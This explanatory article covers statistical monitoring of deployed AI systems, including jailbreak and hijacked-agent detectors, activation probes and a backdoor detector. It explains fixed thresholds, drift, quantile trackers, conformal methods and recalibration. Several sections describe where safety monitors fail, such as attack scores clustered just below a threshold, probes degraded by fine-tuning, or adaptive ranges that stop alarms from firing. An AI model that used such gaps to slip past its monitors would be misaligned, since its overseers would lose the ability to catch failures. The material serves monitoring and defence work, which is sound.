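# Monitoring deployed AI systems without fixed alarm thresholds

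## Why does a fixed alarm threshold stop working after deployment?

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring it while people use it, rather than testing it before release. Typically, a program called the monitor reduces each output or each day of operation to a number and raises an alarm when the number is too high. Hospitals run such alarms on models that predict sepsis, factories on images of their products, and chatbot providers on prompts and answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that tests before release are not enough because evaluators mostly run them in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use, and because a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The report lists detecting drift, meaning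 change over time in what a system receives or produces, among the unsolved problems.

The simplest alarm rule is a fixed threshold, a cutoff on the score that someone chooses before deployment and never changes. It takes almost no compute to run, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which compared methods for language models, found a single calibrated threshold simple and effective. But the choice of threshold relies on data from before deployment, and the system processes different data afterward.

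### From score to outcome

Take a detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a language model do what it would otherwise refuse. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested several that read the model's internal computations. When a prompt *x* arrives, the detector computes a score *s*(*x*), higher meaning more suspicious, and raises an alarm if *s*(*x*) > τ. To choose the threshold τ, the operator scores a set of prompts known to be harmless and picks the value that only a small share α of them exceed:

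τ = the (1 − α) quantile of the harmless scores.

With α = 5%, ten of 200 harmless prompts lie above the threshold τ. An alarm may block the answer or send it to a reviewer. The outcome is what someone later finds out about the case, which in this example is whether the prompt was an attack.

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, so it depends on what counts as a case. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the arithmetic for AI agents, which complete tasks in many steps. If each step has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, a harmless ten-step task has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of raising at least one. For a monitor that compares batches of data over time, the natural case is a period without drift. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested 30 days without drift, and the population stability index, a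 common measure of change, raised alarms on nearly every day when batches held fewer than 200 samples.

Monitors that watch a stream also have a detection delay, the time from the start of a real change to the alarm. If a model starts to deteriorate in week 10 and the alarm comes in week 14, the delay is four weeks. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) defines the alarm time as the first time a statistic of the scores so far exceeds a level *b*. Raising *b* makes false alarms rarer but the delay longer.

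AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well a monitor ranks bad cases above harmless ones. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn bad case scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving the alarm threshold cannot change AUROC, because its definition doesn't involve a threshold.

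A *probe* here means one round of the same test given to a deployed system at intervals, such as 200 fixed prompts every week. An *activation probe* is different. It is a small classifier that computes a score from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model produces on the way to an answer.

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives two conditions for a fixed threshold to keep its intended false-alarm rate. The calibration scores must be effectively independent draws from the future normal population, and the process that produces the scores must stay the same. The sample must also be large enough. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most α needs at least log 0.05 / log(1 − α) independent harmless cases, which is 59 for a rate of 5% and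 about 300 for 1%. A larger sample does not protect against drift, which Xie notes can enter a language-model system through the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, user feedback or the refusal policy.

A made-up example shows how drift affects a monitor. The monitor's scores for harmless cases are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Scores for bad cases are also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation but a mean of 75. One case in ten is bad. The operator fixes the threshold at 66.5.

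| Situation | False-alarm rate | Bad cases caught | Alarms that are right | Ranking (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 5% | 80% | 64% | 0.96 |
| All scores rise by 10 | 26% | 97% | 29% | 0.96 |
| All scores fall by 10 | 0.4% | 44% | 92% | 0.96 |
| Bad cases become rarer, 1% instead of 10% | 5% | 80% | 14% | 0.96 |
| Bad cases now score around 55 instead of 75 | 5% | 13% | 22% | 0.64 |

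### All scores move

When every score rises by 10 points, the number of false alarms increases fivefold. A fall of 10 points is worse because the monitor raises fewer alarms and misses more than half of the bad cases, even though there are hardly any false alarms and nearly every alarm is justified. Neither shift changes how the monitor ranks the cases, so moving the threshold by the same 10 points restores the results in the first row of the table exactly.

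Tehabsim and colleagues measured such shifts by setting thresholds for 5% false alarms on a curated collection of instructions, then applying them to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the language model it was attached to. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most combinations of detector and model exceeded that. Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false-alarm rate down to between 3.2% and 5.4%. On the model Llama-2, it also cut MTK's average detection rate across twelve types of attack from 96.5% to 57.0%, so much of the earlier detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

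Smaller gaps appear even between two collections of real conversations. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one pool of harmless chats flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. In Gao's audit of activation probes, thresholds meant to produce 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0%. *SpecGuard* (2026) studies a detector of hidden backdoors in language models across four kinds of task, and finds that the signal's normal level varies by task while backdoored inputs remain distinguishable. It proposes keeping the detector and recalibrating it on representative traffic.

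When a hospital model sets off more alerts, the count alone doesn't show whether its scores have drifted upwards or more patients are sick. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a widely used sepsis model, with an alert threshold of 6, as COVID-19 arrived. Between three weeks before and three weeks after the first case, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. Some of the additional alerts may have been, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

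### Bad cases become rarer or more common

In the fourth row of the table nothing has happened to the monitor. It flags 5% of harmless cases and catches 80% of bad ones, as before. But with 100 bad cases in 10,000 instead of 1,000, it now finds about 80 of them among some 490 false alarms, and a reviewer who used to be right to trust an alarm is now usually wrong to. If π is the share of bad cases, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

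π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Real attacks often make up less than 1% of an agent's runs. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of runs are attacks, 7.6% of its alarms are correct, which means 12.2 false alarms for every true one. When 0.1% are attacks, the calculated share of correct alarms falls to 0.4%. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, reports 4.0% precision for GPT-5.1 when 2% of entries are bad. The share of bad entries affects whether any of these tools is worth running, though not which one catches more errors per false alarm.

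If only the share of bad cases has changed, and harmless and bad cases each score as they did before, the operator can correct exactly for the change. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the correction as an application of Bayes' theorem, in which the operator multiplies the old odds that a case is bad by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old. A score that meant a 50% chance that a case was bad when one case in ten was bad means about 8% when one in a hundred is. The operator has to know the new share before moving the threshold, and that usually requires outcomes. In the made-up example, raising the threshold to 75 increases precision from 14% to 45% but reduces the share of bad cases caught from 80% to 50%.

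Base rates and score levels also vary together from place to place. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cutoff needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across four US health systems. Each system had tuned the model to its own patients, so the scores were not quite the same, but a cutoff copied from one system to another would have worked badly. Precision at those cutoffs ranged from 13% to 26% and did not simply follow the frequency of sepsis. The system with the lowest incidence, 2.2%, had higher precision than one with 5.9%, because its model raised far fewer false alarms.

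### The scores stop separating good from bad

No change of threshold fixes the problem in the last row. To catch 80% of the bad cases again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to about 46.6, where the monitor flags 63% of the harmless ones. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate, which an operator is most likely to watch, has stayed at 5% throughout.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) produced this failure by updating the model a monitor was trained on. He trained activation probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and tested them again after twelve kinds of routine update, covering 2,520 combinations of model, monitoring task, update, layer and training sample. Quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, had little effect, lowering AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of combinations in any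 quantization family. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, caused drops that large in 43% to 54% of combinations, and AUROC ended below 0.70 in nearly 14%. Probes for personal information degraded most, and probes for refusals degraded least.

Most of the information was still there. Activation probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the signal to a different direction in the activations. In his repair test, Duan fixed all 111 combinations that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels. So this third failure can sometimes be fixed, but by correcting the score rather than the threshold.

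A decade of clinical change seems to have had a similar effect on another sepsis model, in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*. The model was trained on intensive-care admissions from 2008–2010. When it was applied in 2017–2019 with a fixed risk threshold of 10%, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients. If all the scores had only shifted in the same direction, one type of error would have increased and the other decreased. Both increased, which suggests that the model ranked patients by risk somewhat less accurately.

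Good ranking on average does not guarantee a usable threshold either. Tehabsim and colleagues found that, for one family of attacks on Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but detected only 0.2% of the attacks with a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. On Llama-2, the same detector caught 11% of that family at a realized false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%. The attacks' scores were clustered just below the threshold, which has little effect on AUROC because it averages over every possible threshold.

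Statisticians classify drift differently. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) distinguishes covariate shift (the inputs change, but the relation between input and class does not), prior probability shift (only the proportions of the classes change) and concept shift (the relation between input and class changes). The change in the share of bad cases above is a prior probability shift. The other two failures are harder to classify. If the score is the input, a uniform rise of 10 points is formally a concept shift, because a score of 70 no longer means what it did, but it is the easiest of the three failures to correct.

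### What “without a fixed threshold” means

Every alarm rule keeps some number fixed. The quantile formula contains two numbers, the share of harmless cases the operator will tolerate flagging (α) and the score that triggers the alarm (τ). A conventional monitor computes τ from α once and keeps both fixed. The alternatives fix a tolerance such as α, the length of a window of recent data, a step size or a significance level, none of which refers to a particular raw score. If all scores rise by 10, a tolerance of 5% of harmless cases still applies, but the threshold that meets it moves from 66.5 to 76.5.

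Three families of methods avoid a fixed threshold. Recalibration uses recent data to adjust the threshold or the conversion of scores into probabilities. Its simplest form is the quantile tracker, a threshold that rises after each alarm and falls slightly after each quiet step, so that alarms occur at a chosen long-run rate. Trend tests check whether the results of successive probes rise more consistently than chance allows, with the number of probes and the significance level chosen in advance. Cumulative tests add up evidence across observations against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, and raise an alarm when the total passes a level derived from the tolerated probability of a false alarm. With the modern version, the e-process, the operator can check the total after every observation without pushing the probability of a false alarm above that limit.

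Each monitoring method makes an assumption about what normal looks like. A fixed threshold treats the calibration sample as normal. A quantile tracker treats the recent past as normal, and *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) argues that the mechanism that keeps its alarm rate on target also adjusts to slow change, whatever the cause. The tracker should adjust if scores gradually rise by 10 because users have begun to write longer prompts, but it also adjusts if they rise because the model is getting worse. A trend test assumes that normal scores have no slope, so a slow, harmless change in the users can look like deterioration.

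A cumulative test needs a stable reference to measure departures from. The test in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) checks whether a model's stated probabilities remain calibrated, and it reacts to any departure, including an improvement. If the stream was never stable, the test's long-run false alarm rate may rise. A justified alarm also means that the reference is out of date. Xie advises that the old guarantees may then have to be suspended and rebuilt under the new conditions.

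## How can an alarm threshold adjust itself as data arrive?

The most direct method recomputes the threshold from recent scores. The operator picks a window length *W* and a tolerated alarm rate, say 10%, and at every step sets the threshold to the 90th percentile of the last *W* scores. When all scores rise, high scores gradually replace low ones in the window, so the threshold rises too. The difficulty is choosing *W*.

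### Short and long windows

In the made-up monitor, with scores divided by 100, harmless cases have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If every case is harmless, the true 90th percentile is 0.628, but a window of *W* scores only estimates it. If the scores are also independent, the false-alarm rate typically misses the 10% target by √(0.1 × 0.9 / *W*). That is about 7 percentage points for a window of 20 scores and about one point for a window of 1,000. With the 20-score window, the monitor may flag 4% of harmless cases in one stretch and 16% in another although nothing has changed.

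A threshold set from a long window adjusts slowly. If all scores jump by 0.10, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 39%. By the time new scores fill half the window, the threshold has reached 0.694 and the monitor still flags 17% of harmless cases. The rate returns to 10% only after *W* steps, and by then the monitor has raised roughly *W*/10 extra false alarms.

In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) forecast the daily volatility of share prices, with a range around each forecast meant to contain the true value on 90% of days. One version set the width of the range using the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. This version failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when most of those days still came from calmer years.

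### The quantile tracker

A quantile tracker stores no window, only the current threshold *q*, and changes it a little after every score:

*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + η(*e*(*t*) − α).

Here *e*(*t*) is 1 if the score at step *t* exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η is a step size in the same units as the scores. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 and a step without an alarm lowers it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so one alarm offsets nine steps without one. Three alarms in ten steps raise the threshold by 0.10, and a long run without alarms lowers it until some score exceeds it.

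Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, named the rule and derived it from a standard way of estimating percentiles. The method assigns a penalty of 0.9 per unit of distance when a score lies above the threshold and 0.1 per unit when it lies below. The threshold with the lowest average penalty is the 90th percentile. After each score, the tracker moves the threshold slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest penalty, which gives the update above.

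The step size has the same effect as the window length. The table compares the two on the made-up harmless scores. The tracker's figures come from formulas in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, and the window's come from the usual approximation for a sample percentile.

| Rule | Typical error of the threshold when nothing changes | Extra false alarms after a lasting jump of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 20 scores | 0.038 | 2 |
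| Window of 100 scores | 0.017 | 10 |
| Window of 1,000 scores | 0.005 | about 100 |
| Tracker, η = 0.05 | 0.036 | 2 |
| Tracker, η = 0.01 | 0.016 | 10 |
| Tracker, η = 0.001 | 0.005 | 100 |

So the tracker still involves a trade-off between a steady threshold and one that adapts quickly. Its advantages are that it needs almost no memory and that its guarantee holds for any sequence of scores within a fixed range, even one an adversary chose.

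### Why the alarm rate ends up on target

The proof takes a few lines. Each update changes the threshold by η(*e*(*t*) − α), so over *T* steps the changes add up to

*q*(*T* + 1) − *q*(1) = η × (number of alarms − α*T*).

Dividing by η*T* gives

alarm rate − α = (*q*(*T* + 1) − *q*(1)) / (η*T*).

The right-hand side shrinks as *T* grows, provided the threshold cannot run away. Suppose all scores lie between 0 and *B*, and the threshold starts in that range. Once the threshold is above *B*, no score can exceed it, so it falls. Once it is below 0, every score exceeds it, so it rises. A single update can carry it past either end by less than one step, and it therefore stays within an interval of width *B* + η. The alarm rate after *T* steps can differ from α by at most

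(*B* + η) / (η*T*).

For scores between 0 and 1 and η = 0.05, the bound is 21/*T*. After 10,000 steps, the alarm rate is within 0.21 percentage points of 10%, whatever the scores were. After 100 steps, the bound is 21 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

The proof uses no information about failures. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) makes this point about a closely related method, whose guarantee holds even if completely random output replaces the predictions. An operator could likewise feed the quantile tracker random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a monitor's scores and still get alarms on 10% of steps. A system that never fails would also set off alarms on 10% of steps, because whenever the alarms stop, the threshold falls until they resume.

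The proof also gives no guarantee for any particular day. With the same settings, a tracker whose threshold is near 0 can raise 23 alarms in a row if every score suddenly equals 1, and one whose threshold is near 1 can raise none for about 200 steps if the scores drop to 0. Both sequences are consistent with a perfect long-run rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls a guarantee on the average over a stream weaker, and *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that any guarantee for every single time point requires assumptions about the data. Without such assumptions, an alarm can keep its false-alarm rate below a small α at every step only if it almost never goes off.

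### Adjusting a confidence level

The tracker's guarantee derives from adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in the paper with the share prices. Conformal prediction turns a model's forecast into a range, or a set of possible answers, that should contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. It scores past forecasts by how far they were from the outcome and uses a high percentile of those scores to set the width of the next range. If past and future cases are interchangeable, the 90th percentile gives ranges that contain the outcome about 90% of the time. When conditions change, the ranges may contain it much less often.

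Gibbs and Candès keep the window of past scores but change the percentile they read from it. If α(*t*) is the current level, the next range uses the 1 − α(*t*) quantile, and once the outcome is known the level becomes

α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ(α − err(*t*)),

where err(*t*) is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and γ is a step size. With a target of α = 0.1 and their γ of 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Ten misses in a row move the method from the 90th percentile to the 94.5th, which widens the next range.

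Because the level is a proportion, γ needs no adjustment when the scores change units, and the scores may be arbitrarily large. The same summation proves that the miss rate approaches α, but the bound on the gap between them is loose. With γ = 0.005 it is 181/*T*, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 days. The method did much better on real prices, where the hit rate over two-year periods stayed as close to 90% as it would have if each day were an independent draw with a 90% chance of a hit. Gibbs and Candès plotted four of the twelve stocks they examined, choosing ones on which the unadjusted window had clearly failed, and report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

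The guarantee depends on the range becoming infinitely wide when the level falls below 0, so that the next outcome cannot be a miss. At γ = 0.005 that takes 23 misses in a row from the starting level, but at γ = 0.1 it takes two. In a test on Amazon's share price, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the method with γ = 0.1 kept its hit rate very close to 90% by frequently giving infinite ranges. A quantile tracker that adjusted the width directly stayed similarly close with much milder corrections. If a monitor raises an alarm when an outcome falls outside its forecast range, no outcome, however bad, can set off the alarm while the range is infinite.

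### Alarms or outcomes

The tracker and adaptive conformal inference use nearly the same formula but require different information. To compute the error in adaptive conformal inference, someone has to observe the outcome before the next update. The tracker's *e*(*t*) records only whether the monitor raised an alarm, so the tracker can run even where outcomes never become known. It controls how often the monitor raises alarms, whether or not they are justified.

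That matters as soon as the stream contains bad cases. Suppose again that one case in ten is bad, and that bad cases have a mean score of 0.75. A tracker with a small step size and a 10% target settles at a threshold of about 0.69, where it catches 73% of bad cases and flags 3% of harmless ones. If bad cases become twice as common, the alarm rate rises at first, and the tracker raises the threshold to about 0.755. It then flags 10% of all cases again, but catches only 48% of the bad ones. If bad cases instead fall to one in a hundred, the tracker lowers the threshold to 0.63 to keep flagging 10% of cases, and 91% of its alarms are false. This may suit a team that can review a fixed number of cases a day, because its workload stays constant, but the proportion of failures it catches depends on how many there are.

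When outcomes are available, the operator can make the updates depend on errors instead. The long-run target applies to the false-alarm rate if the threshold changes only after cases that turn out harmless, and to the miss rate if it changes only after failures. For example, to miss no more than about one failure in five, the operator could lower the threshold by 0.04 after each missed failure and raise it by 0.01 after each one caught. The bound is again 21 divided by the number of updates, but now only failures count as updates. If one case in a hundred is a failure, reducing the bound to 2 percentage points takes about 100,000 cases.

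Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, generalised adaptive conformal inference to any bounded measure of error. Their method, rolling risk control, adjusts a setting θ that makes the system more cautious as it rises:

θ(*t* + 1) = θ(*t*) + γ(*l*(*t*) − *r*).

The loss *l*(*t*) is computed from the outcome, and *r* is the level of loss the operator will tolerate. The loss can be 0, 1 or a fraction, such as the proportion of an image's pixels that the system got wrong. For the average loss to approach *r* exactly, the most cautious setting must always give a loss below *r*, and the least cautious setting must always give a loss above it.

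An alarm threshold can easily violate the second condition. Suppose the operator counts a loss of 1 for each missed failure and 0 for everything else, and wants the average loss over all cases to be 1%. A harmless case has no loss even if the monitor never raises an alarm, so the threshold keeps rising during a long harmless period. After 10,000 harmless cases, it takes about 100 missed failures in a row to bring the threshold back to where it was, and the average loss is still on target. Feldman and colleagues' one-sided result, that the average loss cannot exceed *r* in the long run, still holds here, but it doesn't rule out 100 consecutive misses. Capping the threshold at the highest possible score prevents the build-up without breaking the limit on average loss.

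A method can also meet its target on average while making too many errors where they matter most. Feldman and colleagues tested their method on video from a car, estimating the distance of every pixel with ranges meant to contain the true distance for 80% of them. The method met this target overall, but in 17% of frames the ranges were right for less than 60% of the pixels in the centre of the image. They then added a second target, limiting such failures to 10% of frames, and updated a separate setting for each target. Failures in the centre fell to 9.9% of frames, and the overall share of correct pixels rose to 85.6%, so the ranges were more cautious than the first target required. The theorem for several targets assumes that enough caution brings every loss below its limit. It therefore cannot guarantee an operator low rates of both false alarms and misses, because alarming on every case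 removes the misses but makes every harmless case a false alarm.

Misses may also cluster. On five data sets, including electricity prices and road traffic, Feldman and colleagues' method achieved 90% coverage, but its misses followed one another more often than chance would explain. Feldman and colleagues then replaced the loss with a counter of consecutive misses, which resets after a hit. For independent misses at a 10% rate, the counter averages 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Holding the average at that value reduced the clustering. It also limits the long-run miss rate to one ninth, slightly more than 10%, because the counter is at least 1 during every miss.

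### Changing the step size and adding a forecast

All these rules need a step size, η, and no single value suits both quiet and turbulent periods. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani suggest setting η to a tenth of the highest score in a recent window, so that it at least adapts to the scale of the scores. They then treat the tracker as one part of a PID controller, which engineers use to hold a temperature or speed at a set value. A PID controller combines proportional, integral and derivative corrections.

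The tracker supplies the proportional part. The integral part adds a correction that grows steeply as the accumulated excess of errors over the target gets large. In a test on Google's share price with a deliberately small η, this steadied the hit rate for most of the period but less so near the end, because after a long run the accumulated total is a poor measure of recent errors. A total over a recent window would avoid that. In place of the derivative part, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a "scorecaster", a second model that forecasts the next threshold from patterns in past scores. If harmless scores rise every Monday, the monitor could raise its threshold on Sunday night, before they trigger alarms.

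During ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the official ensemble's 80% ranges for COVID-19 deaths in California missed the true number eight times. With the full controller they missed it three times, because the scorecaster had data from other states where the same wave was under way. On series without predictable patterns, such as some of the share prices, the scorecaster added noise and could make the results worse. The long-run guarantee holds however good or bad the scorecaster is, so it can't help in choosing one. A scorecaster that learns a steady upward trend will raise the threshold ahead of it, even if the trend means performance is getting worse.

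Another approach is to shrink the steps over time. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that with a constant step, the threshold will rise above every possible score and fall below every possible score infinitely often, even if the scores are independent and their distribution never changes. With η = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the proof relies on runs of 23 extreme scores, which may not occur in the lifetime of any system. Everyday fluctuations matter more, and the table above shows that they are large at this step size. A typical error of 0.036 in the threshold moves the false-alarm rate between about 5% and 18%.

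If the step size at time *t* is proportional to *t*^(−0.6), the threshold converges to the correct percentile when the data are stable. The guarantee for arbitrary data still holds but is weaker. With scores between 0 and 1 and a first step size of 1, the alarm rate over 10,000 time steps is guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the target, compared with 0.21 percentage points for a constant step size of 0.05.

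The experiments used electricity demand in New South Wales, which changes over time, and a shuffled set of photographs, which does not. Both kinds of step reached 90% coverage overall. The constant step looked better when coverage was averaged over windows of 1,000 time steps, because it stayed closer to 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. After a few chance misses, the constant-step tracker made the next range so wide that it was bound to contain the outcome. An operator who looks only at the alarm rate would therefore prefer the constant step, even though its threshold is less reliable at any given moment.

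Shrinking steps are a drawback for monitoring because the tracker responds more and more slowly to change. By step 10,000, the step size is 0.004 and the threshold is almost fixed. The paper's remedy is to enlarge the step again when the data seem to have shifted, and the guarantee still holds if this happens rarely enough. But this remedy requires a way to detect shifts, which is what the monitor was meant to provide.

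### The threshold as accumulated evidence

Rolling risk control can be read as a detector. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that its setting θ is a starting value plus γ times a running sum of each past loss minus the tolerated level. If the system's true risk is at or below that level, the sum is not expected to rise, so a sustained rise is evidence that the risk has become too high. A cumulative test would raise an alarm when the sum passed a limit. Rolling risk control has no such limit and instead makes the system more cautious as the sum rises, which works only if more caution reliably reduces the loss.

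Deciding how large the sum must be to justify an alarm is a separate problem. Timans and colleagues also tried raising an alarm whenever the plain running average of the losses exceeded the tolerated level, but they got too many false alarms.

For a tracker that adjusts its threshold using its own alarms, the summation above also shows that the rise in the threshold divided by η equals the number of alarms beyond the target. Suppose the threshold climbs from 0.63 to 0.93 over 1,000 steps with η = 0.05. The rise is three times the standard deviation of the harmless scores, but it corresponds to only six extra alarms, which makes the alarm rate 10.6% instead of 10%.

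## How can a monitor relearn from observed outcomes?

A quantile tracker changes the alarm threshold but leaves the score as it is. An operator who finds out how cases ended can correct the score too. The smallest correction adds the same number to every score. Larger corrections refit part of the monitor and can repair more kinds of drift, but they need more outcomes and can do more damage when outcomes are few.

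### Correcting a probability

Suppose a monitor's score is a probability of failure, and it gave each of the last 1,000 runs a score of 10%, but 200 of them failed. Adding 10 percentage points to every score would correct the scores for these runs, but it would turn a score of 95% into 105%. Statisticians therefore add the correction on the log-odds scale, on which a probability *p* becomes log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale 10% is −2.20 and 20% is −1.39, so the correction is 0.81. Adding 0.81 multiplies the odds by 2.25, which changes 1% to 2.2%, 10% to 20% and 50% to 69%.

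The general form has two adjustable numbers, an intercept *a* and a slope *b*:

log-odds of the corrected probability = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the original probability.

Rolling recalibration fits *a* and *b* by logistic regression to the last *W* cases with known outcomes, and repeats the fit as new outcomes arrive. If the operator fixes *b* at 1, the fitted intercept makes the average corrected probability equal to the share of cases that failed. It depends on the spread of the scores as well as their average. If half of the 1,000 runs had scored 2% and half 18%, the average would still be 10%, but the intercept would be 0.91.

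The slope corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose true risk is 75%, and near zero for patients whose true risk is 25%. A slope below 1 pulls such predictions toward the middle. For example, a slope of *b* = 0.5 changes 90% to 75% and 10% to 25%.

If only the frequency of failures has changed, refitting the model's intercept may be enough. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* corrected a model of coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease this way, because 2.4% of patients had the outcome in one cohort and 9.7% in the other. But the relation between inputs and outcome can also change. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after researchers had refitted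 the intercept. The original patients were younger than the new ones, and factors such as cholesterol relate to dementia differently at different ages.

Recalibration with a positive slope cannot change the ranking of cases, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the alarm goes off at a corrected probability of 30%, the correction of 0.81 makes it go off at an original score of 16%. When failures become twice as common, recalibration therefore lowers the threshold on the original score and the monitor raises more alarms, whereas a quantile tracker would raise that threshold.

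### How many outcomes to use

If the slope is fixed at 1 and the cases in a window of *W* have similar scores, the standard error of the intercept is roughly 1 / √(*Wp*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the failure rate. If 20% of cases fail, a window of 50 cases gives a standard error of 0.35, so the corrected probability could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33% when the true one is 20%. A window of 1,000 cases narrows this range to between 18% and 23%. Rare failures need longer windows. If 1% of cases fail, 1,000 cases contain about ten failures, and the intercept is almost as uncertain as with 50 cases at a 20% failure rate.

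But a long window adapts as slowly here as it does when it sets a threshold. If the failure rate jumps from 10% to 20%, a monitor with a 1,000-case window needs about 500 new cases before its estimate reaches 15%, while one with a 50-case window needs about 25.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested this trade-off on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to patients from 2007–2009, when 17.8% died, and applied it to 10,948 patients from 2010–2015, when 13.2% died. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. After each quarter, they updated the model with the latest one to eight quarters of data and tested it on the next quarter. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower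 is better. The ideal calibration slope is 1.

| Update | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, one quarter of data | Brier score, eight quarters | Calibration slope, one quarter | Calibration slope, eight quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Whole model | 15 | 0.118 | 0.113 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

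Refitting the whole model to one quarter of data removed the benefit of updating. Sixty deaths were too few to estimate 15 parameters, and the predictions became far too extreme. AUROC also fell from 0.603 to 0.570. With eight quarters of data, the refit matched the simpler corrections but did not beat them. Recalibration needed little data, although the slope benefited from a longer window. The comparison is somewhat idealised, because each update used deaths within a year of transplant as if they were already known at the end of the quarter.

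Update frequency seems to matter less if the window is long enough. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found that weekly, fortnightly and monthly retraining performed equally well over a simulated five years. Its measure of calibration showed more drift than AUROC, which measures ranking, so an operator who tracked only AUROC would have underestimated the drift.

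### Updating when calibration gets worse

Updates on a fixed schedule can come too late after a sudden change, and they add noise when nothing has changed. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that instead updated a model only when its miscalibration passed a limit. The models predicted the survival of patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19, starting with New York's first wave, when treatments and the mix of patients kept changing. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000. All three types of model did better with these updates than without them.

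*Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that doesn't need a window length chosen in advance. The system maintains a calibration curve, which relates predicted probabilities to observed rates, and adjusts the curve slightly after every outcome. The distance between each prediction and the curve measures miscalibration. A second procedure keeps a window of these distances and compares the older part with the newer part. The system raises an alert only if the newer distances are larger by more than chance allows, and it then drops the older part.

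The remaining window is then the suggested data set for the update. In simulations, most of its cases came from after the drift began. Davis and colleagues report accurate detection in both simulations and case studies. In *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis adds a test for choosing among the possible updates, which favors a simple recalibration unless a full refit would perform better.

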